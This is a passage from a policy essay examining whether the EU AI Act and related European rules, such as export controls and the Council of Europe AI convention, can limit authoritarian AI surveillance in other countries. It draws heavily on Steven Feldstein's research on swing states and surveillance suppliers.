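The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules. eTrade for all argues that this shows a gap between the EU's regulatory ambition and its capacity, and capacity is one of Bradford's five conditions. Csernatoni (2025), a researcher at Carnegie's European centre, had already warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a norm-setter. The delay also holds back the de facto effect, because a company that doesn't yet have to build a compliant hiring tool for Europe has none to sell elsewhere. However, governments may find a law with more realistic deadlines easier to copy, depending on whether the EU keeps to the new dates.

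### Learning instead of following

Crum thinks it is a mistake to see AI regulation as a contest over whose rules win. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which independent governments face a common problem and none of them knows the best solution. Each tries its own rules, watches how the others' rules work, and copies what seems useful. Their laws may converge over time, or stay different because their circumstances differ.

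Feldstein gives two main reasons why this suits AI. The GDPR dealt with privacy, which governments had regulated for decades, whereas the risks of AI are more uncertain. The Act also consists largely of procedures whose details regulators have yet to settle, so the EU has less of a finished standard to export.

South Korea adopted some European ideas and rejected others, much as Crum's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the EU will learn from other countries, but the EU's 2026 amendments are not good evidence of that, because they mainly postponed requirements and did not come from studying another country's law and finding that it worked better.

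### What a copied Act would carry with it

Legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu accept in *Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act may become a global standard, but argue that its spread could undermine the values the EU wants to promote. The Act borrows its structure from product safety law, which relies on checking a product against set requirements. Such checks work reasonably well for hazards the maker can test for, such as a scanner that misses tumours, but badly for fundamental rights. Whether a face search is abusive, for example, depends on who the police are looking for and why, which the maker can't test in advance.

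They were writing about the Act before it became law, and its requirement that public bodies assess the effect on fundamental rights answers part of their criticism. Their argument is still strong for countries outside the EU. Inside the EU, data protection law, national courts and the EU's Court of Justice can catch some of what the Act misses, but a country that copies only the Act gets none of these protections.

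Burns (2024), in *The Real Brussels Effect and Responsible Global Use of AI*, raises a similar worry about surveillance. He warns that European influence could damage democracy in poorer countries by helping to export dangerous AI, and points to loopholes in how the Act regulates surveillance technology. A government could cite the EU's exceptions for police as proof that its own facial recognition programme meets the highest international standard.

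Even a government with better intentions might struggle to make European rules work. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that these rules fit poorly in developing countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. For surveillance, enforcement is the most serious concern. A parliament can easily copy the Act's exceptions for police, but the safeguards attached to them depend on independent courts and regulators, and Feldstein defines his swing states by the weakness of such checks.

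## Whether European rules can restrain authoritarian uses of AI abroad

A European law could limit what police in another country do with AI in three ways. It could stop European companies from selling them the tools, lead that country's government to change its own law, or help make some uses so disreputable that governments avoid them. How well these could work depends on who has AI surveillance, who sells it and why governments want it. Feldstein had studied all three questions before he wrote about the AI Act.

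### Where AI surveillance is

Feldstein built his index from publicly available material. He looked for signs of any of his four types of AI surveillance, including smart or safe cities (networks of thousands of sensors that send live data to city managers). In his 2022 essay, he counted 97 countries with such tools. V-Dem, a research project that rates how democratic countries are, classed 52 of them as democracies.

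These figures include any country found to have the technology, whether its police use facial recognition to find lost children or to track journalists. Public sources miss contracts that governments keep secret, so the true number was probably higher.

Feldstein then looked at 67 swing states, which he chose using V-Dem's scores for electoral democracy and his own qualitative indicators. He found AI surveillance in 44 of them and expected the number to rise. But he reported worrying practices in only some, including India, Nigeria and Singapore. Indian police, for example, used facial recognition in sweeping searches that often targeted poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. In other swing states, either abuse had not emerged or nobody had documented it.

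Some of the systems barely worked. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein spoke to in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater".

Poor results are less reassuring now that the technology is cheaper and better. Feldstein and Joshi write in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that in 2021 a few repressive states, led by China, were the main users of AI. Since then, the falling cost of running advanced models has let states with less capacity use them too. With AI, security agencies can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could by hand.

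Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they think AI was a big factor. The score also reflects censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, so the score alone can't establish how much of the rise came from AI. Italy, an EU member, is among the countries whose scores rose from a low level. Its rise is weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act, because the Act's first bans applied for only part of 2025.

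### Who sells it

Chinese companies lead the market, often helped by state subsidies. In 2022 Feldstein cited estimates that two of them, Hikvision and Dahua, made nearly 40% of the world's surveillance cameras, and that more than 80 countries used Chinese surveillance technology. Of the 67 swing states, 55 belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment.

Companies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, also sell to authoritarian governments. Feldstein's best example is Saudi Arabia:

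| Supplier | Based in | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | Safe cities |
| Google and Microsoft | US | Cloud computing |
| BAE | UK | Mass surveillance systems, including internet interception |
| NEC | Japan | Facial recognition cameras |

Amazon and Alibaba were also considering a joint role in a smart city there. Feldstein explains that most governments, especially rich ones, avoid depending on a single country or supplier, so if one company withdraws, the government probably already knows another. None of the companies in this example is from the EU, so even a total EU ban on exporting surveillance technology would not have stopped any of them.

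Replacing Chinese suppliers with democratic ones might not help much either. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2023) compared imports of AI and other advanced technology with political change in the importing countries from 2010 to 2020. Buying from China was not associated with democratic backsliding, and some buyers of American technology had also become more authoritarian. National trends can hide local abuses, such as one city's use of cameras against protesters. Still, the findings are evidence against the idea that the seller's nationality largely determines how the technology affects a country's politics.

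### The export gap

The AI Act does not forbid a European company from selling abroad what it bans at home. It bars a company in Lyon from selling French schools software that claims to read pupils' emotions, but not from selling the same software to a school in Cairo.

Campaigners raised this problem while lawmakers were still negotiating, but the final law left the gap open. In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Amnesty International adviser Mher Hakobyan called the gap "a flagrant double-standard" because the EU was presenting itself as a leader in trustworthy AI. Hakobyan said that China had used systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs, and that Israeli police had used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem.

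Exporters can argue that a buyer who can't get a system from France will get it from China, so a ban would eliminate European jobs without protecting anyone. The Saudi example supports their claim that buyers would turn to China. But this argument would excuse almost any sale, and it assumes that the alternatives are equally good, which isn't true of every product. The gap also weakens European diplomacy. A French official who urges another government not to use emotion recognition in schools is in an awkward position if a French company sold that government the software.

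### What EU export controls cover

European companies face some limits under another law, the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. It requires them to get a licence from their national government to export listed products, which include some spyware, equipment for intercepting mobile phones and systems for monitoring internet traffic. The regulation covers products like BAE's interception technology, but BAE is British and Britain has left the EU.

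The regulation can also cover surveillance products that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if its government warns that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter discovers this through its own checks, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The main weakness in the export rules is their definition of "cyber-surveillance items", which covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware on a dissident's phone easily meets that definition, but a visible camera on a lamp post does not, even if it recognises faces. European Commission guidance from 2024 says that facial recognition can fall under the definition in some circumstances, but not automatically. The rules therefore cover interception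 tools and spyware better than the street cameras and smart city systems that make up much of Feldstein's index. Banning a use under the AI Act does not make the technology a controlled export.

European export controls serve strategic aims as well as human rights. In his introduction to *New Digital Dilemmas* (Feldstein, Alimardani et al., 2023), Feldstein describes an essay by Brian Kot, who found that Europe had restricted some advanced technology to China for strategic reasons, and that the US had restricted commercial spyware over human rights abuses. Kot concluded that the common belief that the US restricts exports for strategic and economic advantage, while the EU does so to protect human rights, no longer held.

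Generative AI is even harder to control at the border, because a security agency can open an account with an American company or download a model and run it privately. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) argue in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* that leading AI companies should do more to stop repressive governments from misusing their products against people in other countries. The AI Act gives the EU some influence over these companies because it regulates the largest general-purpose models. However, the EU's code of practice for those models concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Helping a government track exiles isn't one of them, though companies must also consider other serious risks.

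### Countries that must adopt EU law

The EU has far more power over a government that wants to join it, because a candidate must adopt EU law, including the AI Act, by the time it becomes a member. Feldstein's appendix makes it possible to sort his swing states by their relationship with the EU, though he did not do so himself. It also gives each country a digital repression score, where higher means more repressive. The table divides the countries roughly at a score of zero and uses their candidate status at the end of 2025.

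| Relationship with the EU | Swing states | Number scoring above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 7: Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovenia | 0 |
| Candidates | 8: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Ukraine | 2 (Serbia and Ukraine) |
| Neither | 52 | 27 |

The EU therefore has the most legal power over countries where digital repression was already lowest. The ten swing states with the highest repression scores, including Colombia, Lebanon, India and Iraq, are all outside Europe and have no prospect of joining the EU. Membership may have helped keep members' scores down, although the EU also tends to admit countries that are already less repressive.

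Serbia is the most interesting case because its government faces weak checks, uses a Chinese supplier and has a strong reason to adopt European law. Its score for electoral democracy, 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, was the lowest of all 67. The government had hired Huawei to build a camera network that would soon "cover every significant street and passageway" of Belgrade. Serbia has been negotiating to join the EU since 2014.

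If Serbia joined the EU, its police could use the Belgrade cameras for live identification only under the Act's conditions, including a national law and outside approval. They could still search recorded footage under looser rules, and the city would not have to take down any cameras. The Act's effect would depend largely on whether Serbia's courts were willing to refuse police requests.

A candidate country does not have to follow the Act before it joins the EU, and it may lose interest in membership. Georgia's government suspended its push for accession talks in 2024, and a year later the European Commission called the country a candidate in name only. After a country joins, the EU can no longer threaten to keep it out, and it can be slow to respond to a member, as with Hungary's use of facial recognition against Pride marchers.

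### Why governments buy it

The 52 swing states that are neither EU members nor candidates had their own reasons for wanting surveillance, and these work against European influence. Feldstein warned against explaining their choices only by what China sells. India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya variously faced terrorism, insurgencies and large numbers of refugees, so it was logical for them to invest in sophisticated systems. Neighbours also influence these choices. Feldstein cites the political scientist Akın Ünver, who argues that when one country buys cheap Chinese surveillance technology, its rivals may turn to the same suppliers to catch up.

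A government with a serious security problem can copy the AI Act and still keep most of the AI uses it wants, because the Act makes exceptions for terrorist threats and national security. Without independent courts, the terrorism exception may cover whatever the government calls terrorism.

Domestic politics also affects how governments use the technology after they buy it. In earlier research, Feldstein found a strong relationship between limits on political freedom and later abuse of surveillance technology. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, likewise argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on a country's institutions, the strength of its civil society and how it adopts the technology. If so, a foreign law that improves the product but doesn't change the country's courts or press will have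 limited effect.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A treaty could reach some countries that will never join the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI came out of the effort Feldstein had mentioned in 2022. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The first signatories included the US, the UK, the EU and three of Feldstein's swing states (Georgia, Israel and Moldova). Countries that sign the treaty are not bound by it until they ratify it.

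Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Feldstein reported some experts' worry that talk of "AI ethics" creates no enforceable duties, and the convention addresses this for countries that ratify it. But its duties are much more general than the AI Act's. It has no list of banned uses, and governments only have to consider whether they need bans.

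Burns objects that the convention excludes private companies, national security, defence and research, and offers no substantive remedies. He slightly overstates the problems with companies and remedies. The convention covers companies acting for public authorities, and governments must address risks from other companies, though they can choose how. It also requires remedies for human rights violations but leaves their form largely to national law. His point about national security is stronger, because governments could abuse this exemption in the same way as the one in the AI Act.

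The gap is wider still for weapons. Feldstein warns in his later commentary *On Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and the Implications for Human Rights* of a "norms vacuum" as AI systems become more powerful and spread faster. Neither the AI Act nor the convention fills it, since both leave out defence.

### Changing what governments regard as acceptable

European rules could still matter in countries that never adopt them, if campaigners there can point to a use that the EU has banned and ask why their own police need it. Feldstein's examples show that public pressure sometimes works without any such rule. In the Philippines, campaigners and members of parliament greatly delayed funding for a surveillance project with Huawei. The Canadian company Sandvine faced a public backlash over its dealings in Belarus. A well-known list of bans would probably make such campaigns easier,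 though it is hard to find one that succeeded because of the AI Act.

Authoritarian governments also promote their own norms. Asmolov (2026), in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, argues that their influence goes beyond propaganda and surveillance and may shape how other countries govern AI. He studies "AI sovereignty", roughly the idea that each state should control AI on its own terms. This idea can be a cover for repression, but Feldstein's 2023 introduction also describes Arindrajit Basu's argument that digital sovereignty can help smaller states protect their interests against powerful companies and countries. The EU has used similar language to justify its own rules, which makes it awkward for the EU to object when others invoke sovereignty to reject them.

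In an essay in the same collection, Ünver argues that for many poorer countries ethical AI is a "luxury" compared with the need to use the technology for economic and political gain. Feldstein makes a similar point about countries anxious to catch up.

### Feldstein's remedies

Feldstein never expected European law alone to restrain authoritarian uses of AI abroad. In 2022 he asked democracies for binding rules grounded in human rights law, assessments of a system's effect on human rights before the state uses it, more oversight by civil society, an international body dedicated to surveillance issues, and coalitions of like-minded states.

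The EU has gone furthest in making rules and requiring assessments by public bodies, but only within its own borders. The Act does not require exporters to assess what a foreign police force will do with their products. Feldstein mentioned a proposal by the campaign group Privacy International that could narrow this gap by writing safeguards such as transparency, oversight and redress into contracts between companies and governments. A European supplier could demand such terms from a foreign buyer if it were willing to risk the sale.

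Feldstein wanted the international body to develop norms, sponsor research and bring activists together with engineers before harmful products reached the market. It would have barred governments and companies with bad records, including Egypt, Pakistan, Clearview AI and the spyware maker NSO Group. He wanted to avoid the problem of the UN Human Rights Council, where repressive governments routinely win seats. But the governments most likely to abuse surveillance would then have no say in the norms and could easily dismiss them as someone else's. Such a body would probably do more to restrain suppliers and undecided governments than to restrain committed autocracies.

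The coalition of democracies has fared worst. Feldstein (2025), in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, contrasts President Biden's strategy of "digital solidarity", meant to unite countries that respect rights, with Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Vance promised to resist attempts by others, including Europe, to regulate American technology. Feldstein thought many countries were moving the same way, and wrote, "Digital solidarity is out. Tech sovereignty is in." A year later, he and Joshi listed the US among the countries where digital repression had risen, and described a shrinking pool of countries able to fight the trend.

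In their 2026 introduction, Feldstein and Joshi write that exposing corruption and getting around state-controlled media helped to unseat Hungary's government, and that young protesters organising on social media forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. These cases fit Feldstein's view that swing states still have room for opposition, but they don't show that citizens can reliably stop a surveillance programme, because all three countries had problems that went far beyond AI.

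That opposition depends on information that governments often refuse to give. Eduardo Ferreyra, an Argentine campaigner whom Feldstein cites, found that officials avoid publishing surveillance contracts and delay or ignore requests for them. European governments could help by publishing details of the surveillance exports they license, including the product and the buyer. Activists in Nairobi or Belgrade could use those details immediately, even if their own parliaments never copied the AI Act.
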